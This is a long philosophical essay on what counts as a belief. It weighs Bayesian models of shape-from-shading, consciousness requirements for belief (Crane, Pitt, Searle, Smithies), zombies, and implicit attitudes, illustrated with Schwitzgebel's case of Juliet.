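*P*(image) is the sum of the two products, 0.58, and dividing each product by it gives the posterior. Turning the picture upside down swaps the likelihoods, so the products become 0.06 and 0.36, and the posterior for convex falls to 0.14. The model therefore contains two relevant "beliefs", one about the disc, which changes with each picture, and one about the light, which carries over from one picture to the next. More realistic models spread the distribution for the light over every direction, since, as *Where is the light?* points out, people are unlikely to assume that light comes only from above or below.

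The assumption about light is not fixed. Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011), in *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak*, note that most images contain evidence about the lighting, such as shadows, that contradicts the assumption. They found that this evidence affected the shapes people saw more than the assumption did. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, tested the effect of a real lamp by asking observers whether discs printed on paper were bumps or cavities. Under overhead light, all five saw every disc as if it were lit from above. In a dark room with a lamp below the paper, six of 14 saw shapes that fitted the lamp, as did seven of nine when a board blocked direct light from reaching the paper. In the model, if the lamp lowered the probability of light from above to 0.3, the posterior for convex would be 0.39,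 and the disc should look like a dent. The groups were small, but a fixed rule could not have produced these results.

### Comparison with ordinary belief

The posterior is most like an ordinary belief in its object, since we can describe it as a confidence of 0.93 in the proposition that the disc is convex. Albarracin and Pitliya say instead that active inference equates the content of such a state with the support of its distribution. But the support cannot be what the observer takes to be so, because the distributions for the upright and inverted pictures have the same support, convex or concave, while the disc looks like a bump in one and a dent in the other. A distribution is better described as giving a probability to each of many propositions. On the coarse-grained conception, this also covers the distribution over light directions, which gives a probability to every range of directions.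 Dewhurst doubts that the brain's predictions are attitudes to anything like sentences, because so many concern edges and gradients and the more abstract ones include emotional and bodily associations.

Weksler points out in *Perception and Disjunctive Belief* that a person can believe that a box is blue or red, but can't see it as being blue or red. Any probability distribution over colours gives a probability to "blue or red", so if seeing and believing were both just distributions, it would be hard to explain why only beliefs can be disjunctive.

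Ordinary belief also seems to be all or nothing, whereas a probability distribution comes in degrees. Dewhurst considers this a crucial difference and quotes an example from the philosopher Andy Clark, in which the brain does not simply represent "CAT ON MAT" but encodes how probable that is compared with the alternatives. But people are more confident of some things than of others, and philosophers call this degree of confidence credence. It is harder to explain how degrees of confidence lead to full acceptance. If we say that a person accepts whatever has a probability above 0.9, we face the problem that worried Dretske. She might accept each of two claims but not both together, because the probability that both are true can fall below 0.9. Clark (2018), in *Beyond the 'Bayesian blur'*, discusses a similar puzzle about why experience seems so definite if perceptual processing is probabilistic,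 since the observer sees a bump and has no impression of a 7 per cent chance of a dent.

She can report the bump, but not the assumption about light that helped to produce it. Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021) measured that assumption in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*. They showed students in Osaka a honeycomb of seven shaded hexagons at 24 different angles and asked each time whether the central one was convex or concave. From the angles at which the answers changed, they calculated that the 20 students whose data they analysed saw the shapes as if the light came, on average, from 22 degrees to the left of overhead, something the students probably could not have told them.

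The same students also judged which of two identical grey surfaces looked darker, which also depends on assumed lighting. Here the assumed direction was almost directly overhead, 1.4 degrees to the left. A second experiment, in Milan, gave 15 degrees to the left for shape and 1.1 degrees to the right for lightness. In Osaka, students with a strong leftward bias in one task did not tend to have one in the other. But 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and an earlier study by the vision scientist Wendy Adams had found correlations between similar tasks. The gap between the averages is better evidence than the lack of correlation that there are at least two assumptions about light. By contrast, someone who believed that the light in a room came from the left could use that belief in judging both shapes and shades of grey.

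The assumption is also isolated from what people know. In satellite photographs of the northern hemisphere with north at the top, the sunlight usually comes from the bottom of the picture, and many viewers see valleys as ridges. A geographer who knows where the sun was will conclude that a river runs along a valley, but may still see it running along a ridge. Proulx describes an experiment by Berbaum and colleagues in which people looked at a real muffin pan lit from below, with mirrors that made the light appear to come from above. When sticks were placed on the pan, their shadows revealed the true direction of the light, but the shape that people saw did not reverse. Experience can change the assumption in other ways. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, Adams and others did this in short training sessions in which people could feel whether a shape was convex or concave. So the assumption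 responds to evidence, but knowing the true lighting often does not change what people see. By Stich's two tests, conscious access and inferential integration, it is subdoxastic.

### Two senses of the word

One way to deal with these differences is to say that "belief" is ambiguous, like "work", which means one thing in physics and another in an office. Active inference gives a good reason to say so, because its equations represent what an agent wants as something it expects. For example, a modeller can represent a thirsty person's wish for water as a high prior probability that she will drink, even if she is lost in a desert and believes, in the ordinary sense, that she will not.

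Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, answer the worry that active inference models leave out desire. They distinguish a mathematical from a psychological level of description. The equations contain no term labelled "desire", but models of decision-making do contain terms that encode what the agent wants and how strongly. They simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, to separate a drive for information from a drive for reward. They allow that models of motor control need not involve desires at all. On this view, a modeller's name for a term does not settle which psychological state it stands for, and a "prior belief" might turn out to be a desire.

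But the two senses must be related in some way, because researchers use one to explain the other. Albarracin and Pitliya describe a theory that people with schizophrenia give too much weight to sensory evidence relative to their prior expectations, and so find patterns that are not there and form delusions. A delusion is something a patient asserts and acts on, so it is a belief in the ordinary sense or close to it. Researchers therefore need to explain how a change in the probability distributions changes what the patient believes.

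### Whether beliefs reduce to distributions

On the simplest account, ordinary beliefs are such distributions. Albarracin and Pitliya say that active inference tries to explain belief in the ordinary sense by formalising it as belief in the probabilistic sense, and *Computational psychiatry* equates psychology with "belief updating in the brain". Part of the appeal is parsimony, which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum name as one of the two main selling points of predictive processing, since a single process would explain everything from perception to behaviour.

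Applying the idea to Moore's paradox shows where it goes wrong. The paradox is that it would be absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", although both halves could be true. *Active Inference dissolves the Moore paradox* explains the absurdity as a conflict in which the brain has high and low confidence in the same belief. But the geographer can sensibly say "It looks like a ridge, but I don't believe that it is one". If a high probability of a ridge in her visual system were already a belief that there is a ridge, her remark should be just as absurd.

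A defender could count only the distributions at higher levels of the hierarchy as beliefs. Dewhurst thinks that these might resemble ordinary beliefs, for example about a whole cat, although he expects even them to be abstract, probabilistic and unlike sentences. Conceptual thought remains a problem, because if the levels run from small and fleeting details to large and stable things, no level seems suited to a thought about both an electron and a galaxy, which people can easily have. The restriction also makes the view much less simple. The defender has to say what makes a distribution a belief, and the obvious candidates are that the person can report it and combine it with her other beliefs.

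The reduction has to cover desire as well. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, define belief-like states as representing which states of the world are most probable, and desire-like states as representing which are most valuable. They warn that a theory of prediction alone may leave important parts of behaviour unexplained. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, replies that we do not need the dichotomy, because desire is a chain of inferences that begins with the agent's feelings and ends with its confidence in particular courses of action. This may be a good theory of how desire works, but wanting rain still differs from expecting it, and an account on which both are inferences must explain how the two inferences differ.

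### Whether the brain only behaves as if it had them

Perhaps the distributions exist only in the scientist's model. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, argue that the success of Bayesian models does not justify taking them literally, because the models are not simpler, more unifying or more rational than their rivals. Anderson (2017), in *Of Bayes and Bullets*, points out that Bayes' rule can update hypotheses, but it can also adjust the settings of a control system that has no hypotheses. A machine that answered "bump" whenever the top of a disc was brighter than the bottom would match the calculation in the table without containing any probabilities. Proulx's results count against a rule that simple, but not against one that also took account of a lamp.

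If the literal Bayesian is right, the brain should weigh several clues according to their reliability. The evidence for this is mixed. *Shading Beats Binocular Disparity in Depth from Luminance Gradients* reports evidence against one standard version of the principle. But Kobayashi and colleagues cite a training study by Adams in which new information about shape and illumination also altered how light or dark surfaces looked. This is easier to explain if several processes draw on the same stored assumption, though the differing angles in Osaka and Milan suggest they do not always do so. According to Murray and Adams (2019), how the visual system represents lighting was still an unsolved problem.

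Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and reason in certain ways, so for them "only as if" is no objection. Someone who behaved in every respect as if she believed that the light came from above would believe it, whatever her brain was doing. But the light-from-above assumption does not count as a belief even on this view, because it affects so little of what people do. The geographer, for example, sees a ridge in the photograph but would not plan a walk along it.

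### Finding the proposition and finding the attitude

A neuroscientist who found a distribution in the brain and knew which propositions it covered still would not know whether it was a belief, since in active inference the same kind of distribution can represent what the agent expects or what it wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the corresponding problem for artificial neural networks. Researchers often look for the concepts that are active in a network, but Chalmers argues that this is not enough, because a network in which *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the proposition is not enough either, because a network that represents a war might treat it as having broken out, give it some probability, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

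Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. Occurrent attitudes would be in the network's activations, and standing ones in its weights, the connection strengths it acquires in training. To avoid disputes about whether such systems have minds, Chalmers also introduces "generalized" propositional attitudes, which require neither a mind nor content structured like a sentence. A mouse's internal map of places counts, and so do a thermostat's representation of the temperature as 60 degrees and its goal of reaching 70. The assumption that light comes from above would presumably count too. The broader term is useful for finding out what a system represents and aims at, but it covers both the geographer's visual assumption and her knowledge of where the sun was, so we cannot use it to decide which of them is a belief.

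## Whether a belief must be open to consciousness

A geographer looking at a satellite photograph can say where the sun was, but she cannot say that her visual system assumes light from above. For Stich, conscious access was one of two marks of belief, along with inferential integration. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is essential, and most hold one of three views:

- Beliefs are themselves conscious. To believe something is to have a certain kind of experience, so a person in dreamless sleep has no beliefs. David Pitt defends this view.
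- Beliefs can exist unconsciously, but they must be able to surface in conscious judgment. John Searle and Declan Smithies defend versions of this view.
- Beliefs need no connection with consciousness, because what matters is how a state stores information and guides action. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, for example, identify beliefs with stored representations, and much of cognitive science relies on states of this kind.

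In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) contrast two earlier philosophers who disagreed in a similar way. David Hume held that a feeling distinguishes belief from imagination, while Alexander Bain held that a readiness to act does. For Bain, a person shows that she believes a gold sovereign is worth twenty shillings by being ready to exchange the shillings for the coin.

### States and episodes

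Tim Crane holds that beliefs are never conscious, which sounds odd, since people are often aware of what they believe. Crane, in *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, gives an argument that we can set out in three steps:

1. A belief persists when the believer thinks about something else, and when she sleeps. Otherwise it could not guide her later actions.
2. Anything conscious is an episode in the stream of consciousness, and it ends when her attention moves on or she falls asleep.
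3. So no belief is conscious.

The visitor to the glass walkway thinks "The glass will hold" for only a second or two, but her belief lasts much longer. According to Crane, the thought brings what she believes to mind, but it is not a conscious copy of the belief. He compares this with knowledge, which people also bring to mind, though nobody talks of an "occurrent knowledge" that disappears a moment later. Lormand, in *Nonphenomenal Consciousness*, similarly thinks that propositional attitudes are never phenomenally conscious, at least in normal human beings.

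Pitt (2016), in *Conscious Belief*, denies that beliefs persist through sleep. We can truly say that a sleeping woman sings well, but we mean only that she is good at it when she sings. Pitt thinks that when we say she believes the glass will hold, we likewise mean that she consciously affirms it when she considers the matter. Similarly, he says, a computer's hard drive contains no photographs, only the means to produce them on a screen. Pitt also questions whether a belief has to last. Someone might accept a thought, act on it and forget it at once, and it seems natural to say that she believed it for a moment.

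Some philosophers hold that what it is like to think a thought determines what the thought is about. There is nothing it is like to have a belief while asleep, so on this view the belief cannot have the same content as the thought that expresses it. Pitt concludes that we have to give up one of three claims: that experience determines the content of thoughts, that thoughts and beliefs can share contents, or that beliefs are unconscious. He gives up the third. Crane (2016), in *Aspects of Psychologism*, agrees that the claims are incompatible but rejects the first. He doubts that anyone can identify the felt quality of a mental state apart from what it represents, since colours, for example, seem to belong to the surfaces of objects.

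In *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, Coleman holds that the qualities that give experience its character can also occur unconsciously, and rejects both Crane's position and Pitt's. Against Crane, Coleman argues that a belief can be active in the mind without being an event. For example, a company's endorsement of a sports team is continuously in force for years, and a pain may be wholly present at a single moment and still be conscious. A belief could therefore be a lasting state that is conscious at some times and not at others.

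Coleman argues against Pitt that unconscious beliefs have effects that a mere disposition to believe could not have. Someone who crosses a busy street while deep in conversation is guided by beliefs about the traffic that she is not thinking about. Merely being able to have those beliefs later would not help her.

The street example is a serious difficulty for Pitt, because the pedestrian's unconscious state steers her, while a sleeping singer's talent does nothing until she sings. He could say that this state is not a belief, but it responds to what she sees and combines with her wish to reach the other side, much as a belief would. Coleman's position is also open to objection. Many philosophers take a felt quality to be nothing more than what something is like for someone, so for them a quality that nobody feels is a contradiction. But someone who accepts unconscious beliefs has to accept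 unconscious qualities only if they think that felt qualities determine content.

Part of this dispute is about the word "belief". Crane and Pitt agree that there are conscious events of accepting something and unconscious states that outlast them. Crane says it would be misleading to call both "belief", because the event ends when the person falls asleep and the state does not. But Pitt accepts this difference, and it does not show which of the two should be called "belief". In his reply to Pitt, Crane also claims that a single unconscious state controls what a person says, consciously thinks and does. This claim is not about the word, and it could be false. Perhaps one state leads the visitor to say that the glass is safe and another makes her step back.

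### Beliefs as parts of an outlook

Even if beliefs are unconscious states, there may not be a separate state for each belief. In *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, Crane (2017) argues that separate states should be countable, at least in principle, yet it would be absurd to say that somebody has 1,758,876 beliefs. He proposes that each person has one large unconscious structure of dispositions, which he calls a "worldview". On his view, when we ascribe a belief to someone, we use a proposition to describe one feature of their worldview, much as Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system to bring out one feature of the atom.

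In one of Crane's examples, Alice, Bert and Carol look at the Houses of Parliament from Westminster Bridge. All three believe this is the British Parliament. But Alice is an expert on the constitution, Bert confuses Britain with England, and Carol thinks the government is based in the building, so they would draw very different conclusions from what they supposedly all believe. Crane thinks the ascription is still true of all three, because it describes a way in which their outlooks are alike.

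Crane takes another example from Daniel Dennett, in which an art critic named Sam praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Crane adds that Sam could nominate his son for an important prize in complete secrecy, but does not. Perhaps Sam does not think his son is a great artist, or perhaps he does but has scruples about helping him. Crane thinks there may be no right answer, because Sam's many dispositions concerning his son do not fit together. If Sam puts his opinion into words, he may partly discover what he thinks and partly make up his mind. Crane therefore holds that unconscious beliefs do not have content in the way conscious judgments do, and that the judgments are generally more specific and definite.

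The difficulty of counting beliefs is weaker evidence than the example of Sam, because it may arise only from tacit beliefs. A defender of separate states can say that only stored beliefs are countable. Crane objects that nobody has given a workable way of telling which beliefs those are. Patterns of forgetting might provide one, since a traveller can forget the name of her hotel and lose almost nothing else. Such a case would be some evidence that she stored the name separately, though it would not show that every belief is stored this way.

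### The Connection Principle

Stich denied that the states that store rules of grammar are beliefs, but he allowed that they represent something. Searle denied that they are mental states at all. In 1990 he defended his Connection Principle, which Block states in *Consciousness and accessibility* as the claim that "unconscious mental states must be in principle accessible to consciousness". The visitor's belief about the steel supports meets this condition even while she is thinking about lunch, but the state in which her visual system registers binocular disparity does not.

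Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, explain Searle's starting point using Superman. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Her belief presents him under one aspect and not another, and Searle called this feature of a state its "aspectual shape". His argument runs roughly as follows:

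1. Every mental state that represents something presents it under some aspects and not others.
2. Only consciousness can explain how a state comes to have such an aspect.
3. While a state is unconscious, nothing conscious is present, only its basis in the brain.
4. So an unconscious state can have an aspect, and be a mental state, only if it could become a conscious thought or experience.

Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that potential consciousness does not do what actual consciousness does. If Lois's thought gets its aspect from her thinking of Superman consciously, it is hard to see how she has a thought with that aspect while she sleeps. Pitt denies that she has the belief while she sleeps, and Searle's premises seem to fit that conclusion better than Searle's own.

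The premise that all mental representation has an aspect is also open to doubt. On the coarse-grained conception of propositions, "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" express the same proposition, because they are about the same man and true in the same possible worlds. Describing Lois's beliefs requires a finer distinction, but it is not obvious that describing the disparity state does. If it does not, Searle has given no reason to deny that the state represents the position of a dot.

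Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that Searle has not found a version of his principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. They consider several versions:

- A creature that is never conscious cannot have states that represent things. Cognitive scientists can accept this, because the people whose unconscious states they study are conscious some of the time.
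- It is conceivable that any unconscious state should be conscious. Linguists can accept this too. They could even accept a pill that let English speakers look into their own minds and report the rules of their grammar.
- For any unconscious state, there could be a conscious thought with the same content. Linguists already have conscious thoughts about the rules of grammar.

Searle's principle conflicts with cognitive science only if it means that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious, and that this is a real possibility, not merely a conceivable one. Fodor and Lepore argue that this version is implausible. A mental state cannot change its kind and remain the same state, so a particular doubt that it will rain could not have been a belief that it will rain. A state's kind depends at least partly on its effects, and becoming conscious usually changes those effects.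 Becoming conscious might therefore change the kind of some states, and the original states would no longer exist.

Their example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. On a standard explanation, each known word has a level of activation, and a person becomes conscious of the word only when this level passes a threshold. Just below the threshold, she cannot produce the word, but her guesses often share its first letter, number of syllables and stress pattern. Above the threshold, she remembers it. These effects are so different that perhaps no tip-of-the-tongue event could have been an event of remembering the word.

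Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical, and a defender of Searle can avoid it by dropping the requirement that the unconscious state itself become conscious. A belief might instead be a state that disposes the believer to make a conscious judgment with the same content. The judgment would have to express the state. Otherwise, a linguist's conscious thoughts about a rule would be enough to make her stored version of that rule a belief.

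In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies accepts that beliefs must be open to consciousness but denies, for empirical reasons, that all representations must be. The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale proposed that one visual pathway in the brain supports conscious recognition of objects and another supports unconscious control of movement. In the Titchener illusion, people misperceive the size of a coin, yet when they reach for it they open their fingers to the right width. If Milner and Goodale are right, an unconscious state represents the coin's size correctly, and its role in controlling the hand makes it the state it is.

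Searle could describe the same process as a brain mechanism that works as if it represented the coin. The disagreement is then partly about the word "mental". But the state that guides the hand is accurate if it fits the coin and inaccurate if it doesn't, and psychologists rely on this to explain the grip. Searle would need a reason other than the state's being unconscious to deny that it represents the coin.

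### Reasons for believing

Smithies connects belief with consciousness by way of rationality. Someone who believes both that a sentence is grammatical and that it is not has made a mistake in reasoning. But if her language system stores a rule that she sincerely denies, she has not been irrational. Nor does it make sense to ask whether it was reasonable for her visual system to calculate depth as it did. Smithies argues from this difference:

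1. Beliefs answer to norms of rationality, and subdoxastic states do not.
2. Some further difference between the two kinds of state must explain this.
3. The best explanation is that a person can become conscious of the content of her beliefs by making judgments, but she cannot become conscious of the content of her subdoxastic states in this way.
4. So a state is a belief only if its content can surface in conscious judgment.

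The claim that beliefs are subject to norms means that what people believe gives them reasons to draw some conclusions and not others. It does not mean that people usually reason well. Smithies takes a belief to be a disposition to judge something consciously when one considers it, not an experience, and people keep this disposition while they sleep.

Smithies considers other explanations of the difference. One appeals to the distinction between a person and her subsystems, but that distinction itself needs explaining. Another appeals to Jerry Fodor's idea that perception and language depend on separate modules, which use only limited kinds of information, while belief draws on everything a person knows. Smithies replies that modularity does not determine which processes can be judged rational or irrational. If a person's expectations affect how things look to her, her visual processing is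 not modular, but it is still neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Some psychologists think people use a specialised module to detect cheating, yet we can criticise a person's reasoning about who has cheated.

Smithies appeals to reflection to explain why consciousness should matter to rationality. On this account, a belief is rational, roughly, if it would survive the believer's ideal scrutiny, and she can scrutinise only what she can find by introspection. Smithies (2019), in a post on Stich's distinction, adds that if a state she cannot access could justify her beliefs, she might be justified in believing something of the form "*p*, and I don't have justification to believe that *p*". Smithies thinks nobody could be justified in believing that.

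A philosopher can agree that such a belief would be absurd without accepting that every reason must be open to introspection. She could say that a hidden state gives a person some reason to believe *p*, but that the person's inability to find this reason prevents them from being fully justified. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far the reasons that justify us must be available to us, and Smithies's conclusion about belief depends on one side of that dispute being right.

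Another difficulty comes from Christopher Peacocke's case of an academic on a hiring committee who sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones but consistently votes against candidates who have them. Peacocke concludes that she really believes that foreign degrees are inferior. Smithies suggests that she may have inconsistent beliefs if she would judge foreign degrees inferior in other settings, such as the local tavern. If she would not do so in any setting, he says, she lacks the belief and it is her conduct that is irrational. But if good evidence about foreign graduates would change her votes, then the state behind them responds to evidence, and it seems fair to criticise that state as unjustified even if she would never put it into words.

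### Access without integration, and integration without access

Smithies compares his explanation with Stich's by changing Stich's example of a speaker who believes that if *r* is a rule of her language, then Chomsky is mistaken. The state that actually stores *r* is neither accessible nor integrated, so Smithies imagines versions of it that are one but not the other.

Suppose the state is accessible but isolated. Whenever the speaker considers whether *r* is a rule, she consciously judges that it is, but she has no tendency to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies thinks she is irrational, because what she believes and judges commits her to that conclusion. A stored state that commits her in this way is a belief, so a state can be a belief without being integrated.

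This is easy to accept if she misses only one inference, but then Stich can accept it too, since ordinary beliefs often fail to combine. For the example to count against him, the state must combine with almost nothing. The speaker would say that *r* is a rule, but she would not teach it, bet on it or be surprised by counterexamples. It is doubtful that she would be judging that *r* is a rule, rather than just having the sentence run through her head with a feeling of conviction. Smithies can reply that a judgment is a judgment because of what it is like to make it. Someone who thinks that judging also involves being ready to use what one judges will reject this reply.

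Now suppose that the state is integrated but inaccessible. The speaker infers that Chomsky is mistaken, but when she considers whether *r* is a rule, she has no inclination to judge that it is. Smithies thinks that this is also irrational because, other things being equal, someone who believes a conditional but is not disposed to accept its "if" clause should not infer its "then" clause. The state therefore gives her no reason to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, and Smithies concludes that it is not a belief.

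The speaker's inference does look bad from her own point of view, but perhaps because she fails to admit what she believes. A man who refuses to lend his brother money because of a repressed belief that his brother cheated him may be irrational in the same way. A conflict between the state that guides a person's inferences and what she is prepared to judge does not show that the state is not a belief.

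People also draw reasonable conclusions from information they cannot state. An experienced nurse may conclude that a patient is getting worse without being able to say what she noticed. Smithies accepts that ordinary reasoning draws on more background information than people can bring to mind at the time. He could say that the nurse could recall each piece on some other occasion, or that she relies on her track record. But if a conclusion were reasonable when neither was true, information could support a belief without being accessible.

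This disagreement is about whether the speaker has a reason to draw her conclusion, not about the word "belief". It would be hard to settle with examples like these, because anyone who already thinks that integration makes a state a belief will also tend to think that an integrated state gives the speaker a reason.

### Endorsement

Overgaard and Salice argue for a similar requirement without relying on a theory of rationality. They want to know whether a group, such as a company, can have beliefs of its own, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit maintain. Their argument has two premises:

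1. To believe *p*, one must take *p* to be true, which they call endorsing *p*.
2. If one is not disposed to bring *p* back in a conscious judgment, one does not endorse *p*.

It follows that one believes *p* only if one is disposed to judge *p* consciously. If a company has no consciousness of its own, it has no beliefs of its own, whatever its members believe. Unlike Searle's argument, this one allows that unconscious states can represent things, so a company could still have states like those that store a speaker's grammar.

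A defender of group belief might say that the argument requires only access consciousness, since a company can retrieve a policy from its records and use it in plans and public statements. Overgaard and Salice doubt that anything could have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. Crane also thinks that access depends on experience, because he takes accessing a belief to mean bringing about a phenomenally conscious event in which its content figures. This is plausible for people, but we can describe how a company retrieves and uses its policy without mentioning experience. The defender can therefore ask what the company's access lacks other than experience.

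The more doubtful premise is that endorsement requires conscious judgment. In his reply to Pitt, Crane points out that "taking to be" can apply either to a long-held conviction or to a passing experience. In a broad sense, a dog that barks under a tree takes the cat to be up there, and we can tell this from its behaviour without knowing anything about its conscious judgments. In a narrower sense, to endorse something is to affirm it when one considers it. This does require conscious judgment, but opponents will deny that every belief involves endorsement of this kind.

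Marley-Payne classes conscious judgment with speech as "intellectual" behaviour and argues that it has no special authority over the rest of what a person does. The dispute is partly about words, because both sides could agree that, in the broad sense, the dog takes the cat to be in the tree, and leave open whether to call this belief.

### Repressed beliefs

The man who refuses to lend his brother money sincerely denies that his brother ever cheated him. If beliefs are stored representations, he can still believe that his brother did, because a representation can guide his actions even if he cannot report it. On Pitt's view, he does not believe it, since he never consciously affirms it and may not be disposed to. Those who think a belief must be able to become conscious may say that he has the disposition but that something blocks it, as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking. Stich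 made a similar exception for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis.

A blocked disposition is difficult to distinguish from no disposition at all. After a year of therapy, the man may say that he always believed his brother cheated him. He may have recovered an old belief or formed a new one by thinking about his own behaviour. The philosopher D. H. Finkelstein proposed that a belief is conscious if the person can express it simply by ascribing it to himself. *Finkelstein on the difference between conscious and unconscious belief* (2004) rejects this and proposes that a belief is conscious if the person has ascribed it to himself without relying on evidence about his behaviour. On both proposals, the man has not made the belief conscious if all he can say is "I must believe that he cheated me, given how I treat him."

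Crane thinks that in such cases there may be no fact about whether the patient recovers an old belief or forms a new one, because interpretation can make definite what was unsettled before. He regards psychoanalytic interpretation as continuous with the ordinary ways people work out what they think. According to Crane, Freud did not discover the unconscious, since Leibniz and Helmholtz had already described unconscious mental states, but he was original in treating it as different in nature from consciousness.

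### Infants and animals

Infants and dogs cannot put their beliefs into words, but no one in this debate requires speech for belief. On Smithies's account, a dog can have beliefs if it can consciously judge that something is so. Smithies thinks that birds can gain knowledge from conscious perception, and Overgaard and Salice accept that some animals have beliefs. They need an account of conscious judgment that does not depend on language. If they are too strict about what counts as a judgment, few animals will qualify as having beliefs, but if they count any experience of how things are, judging will be hard to tell apart from seeing.

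The views differ more clearly over bees and ants. Desert ants have perceptual systems that help to explain their complex behaviour, but Smithies thinks it is an open question whether they are conscious. He must therefore leave open whether they have beliefs, however much biologists learn about how they store and use information. If beliefs are stored representations, the biologists' findings could settle whether ants have them.

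Crane's account is most helpful for describing what animals believe. A dog that chases a cat up a tree does not think of trees as living things, so it seems wrong to say that it shares our belief about where the cat went. For Crane, "The cat went up the tree" is a true but partial description of how the dog takes the world to be, and a scientist could give a more exact one. Similarly, a child who adds numbers correctly in any order shows some grasp of the principle that order makes no difference, though she could not state it.

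### Blindsight

A blindsight patient who guesses that there is an X in the blind part of his visual field is not disposed to judge that there is one, so on Smithies's account his visual state is not a belief. Many who tie belief to stored and widely usable information would agree, because the patient cannot use the information freely in reasoning. Blindsight therefore does little to decide between these views, but it bears on whether an unconscious state can give someone a reason.

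Suppose the patient learns that his guesses are usually right. According to Smithies, he can then reason that he is inclined to guess X, that his guesses are reliable, and that there is therefore probably an X. He knows of his inclination by introspection, and of his reliability from experience or from what others tell him. On this view, his unconscious perception is not part of his evidence. In a comment on Smithies's post, Jonathan Najenson objected that unconscious perception may give the patient evidence once he has learned to trust it.

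Smithies's explanation fits the patient who works through these steps, but it fits the patient with Block's imagined "superblindsight" less well, because he does not infer that there is an X from his own inclinations. On Smithies's account, he counts as believing that there is an X, because he judges it consciously. But it is hard to say what justifies his belief, unless the unconscious perception that produced the judgment does so directly.

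### A creature with no consciousness

A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that functions and behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. Smithies sets out a simple argument that zombies could think:

1. We can coherently conceive of a creature that functions as we do but is not conscious.
2. We cannot coherently conceive of such a creature that lacks thought and belief.
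3. So we can coherently conceive of a creature that thinks but is not conscious.

Smithies accepts that a zombie is conceivable but denies that it would have beliefs. It would have what Smithies calls "z-liefs", states that represent the world and explain its behaviour but do not answer to reasons, because they could not be expressed in conscious judgments. Pitt's view and the endorsement argument also imply that a zombie has no beliefs. On the stored-representation view, a zombie believes whatever its conscious counterpart does.

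Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and think about the weather but are incapable of any behaviour. Smithies finds it coherent to say that they have beliefs, but someone who defines belief by its effects on behaviour cannot agree.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, requires a believer to have only enough of the relevant dispositions. A zombie is disposed to act as a believer would but not to have a believer's experiences, so on his view it may be indeterminate whether it has beliefs. Chalmers holds that we could define a notion of "pseudobelief" without mentioning consciousness, and that it would explain most of what belief explains. This notion would work just as well as belief for predicting whether a zombie would walk out onto the glass.

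Smithies accepts Chalmers's advice to ask what we need the concept of belief for before we argue about the word. He answers that we also need it for assessing people's reasoning, and that the concept of pseudobelief cannot serve this purpose. Suppose a zombie engineer ignores a crack in the glass and declares the walkway safe. We would criticise a conscious engineer who did this as unreasonable. Smithies has to say that this criticism does not apply to the zombie, although it had the same measurements and made the same mistake. Someone who thinks it does apply disagrees with him about more than a word, but no experiment could settle the disagreement, because the two engineers would behave identically.

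## Automatic attitudes that conflict with what a person says

Juliet is a white philosophy professor in the United States who has studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She has sincerely argued for this view many times. But when she looks around the room on the first day of term, some students seem brighter to her than others, and the Black students never seem bright. A good essay surprises her more if a Black student wrote it, although her Black students write good essays as often as anyone else. When she helps to choose an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that an applicant is intelligent if the applicant is Black than if the applicant is white. She may know this and try to correct for it, but she cannot watch herself constantly, and her efforts sometimes turn into condescension.

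Juliet is an invention of Schwitzgebel's, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Unlike the frightened visitor on the glass walkway, whose reaction ends when she steps off, Juliet judges people in this way for years. Philosophers have given five main answers to the question of what someone like her believes:

- She believes that the races are equally intelligent, and something other than a belief causes her contrary reactions (Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman).
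- She does not believe this, whatever she says. She believes that Black people are less intelligent (David Hunter).
- She believes one thing at some times and the other at other times (Darrell Rowbottom).
- She believes both at once (Brie Gertler).
- It is not quite right to say that she believes in equality, and not quite right to say that she doesn't (Schwitzgebel).

Schwitzgebel notes that the other philosophers wrote about slightly different cases and might not all apply their views to Juliet. The second and third answers fit her least well. If she simply believed that Black people were less intelligent, it would be hard to explain why the evidence for equality convinces her and why openly racist remarks shock her. She also doesn't seem to alternate between beliefs, since she can feel surprised by a student's essay while thinking about her reasons not to be.

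### Belief and evidence

Gendler argues that Juliet has an egalitarian belief and a racist alief, an automatic cluster like the one behind the visitor's fear on the walkway. Juliet's might consist of seeing a Black student, expecting little, and being inclined to call on someone else. According to Gendler, this cluster is not a belief because beliefs are "subject to immediate revision" when a person's overall evidence changes. Juliet would change what she says straight away if she found a serious mistake in the research she relies on, but her low expectations have persisted despite many good essays by Black students.

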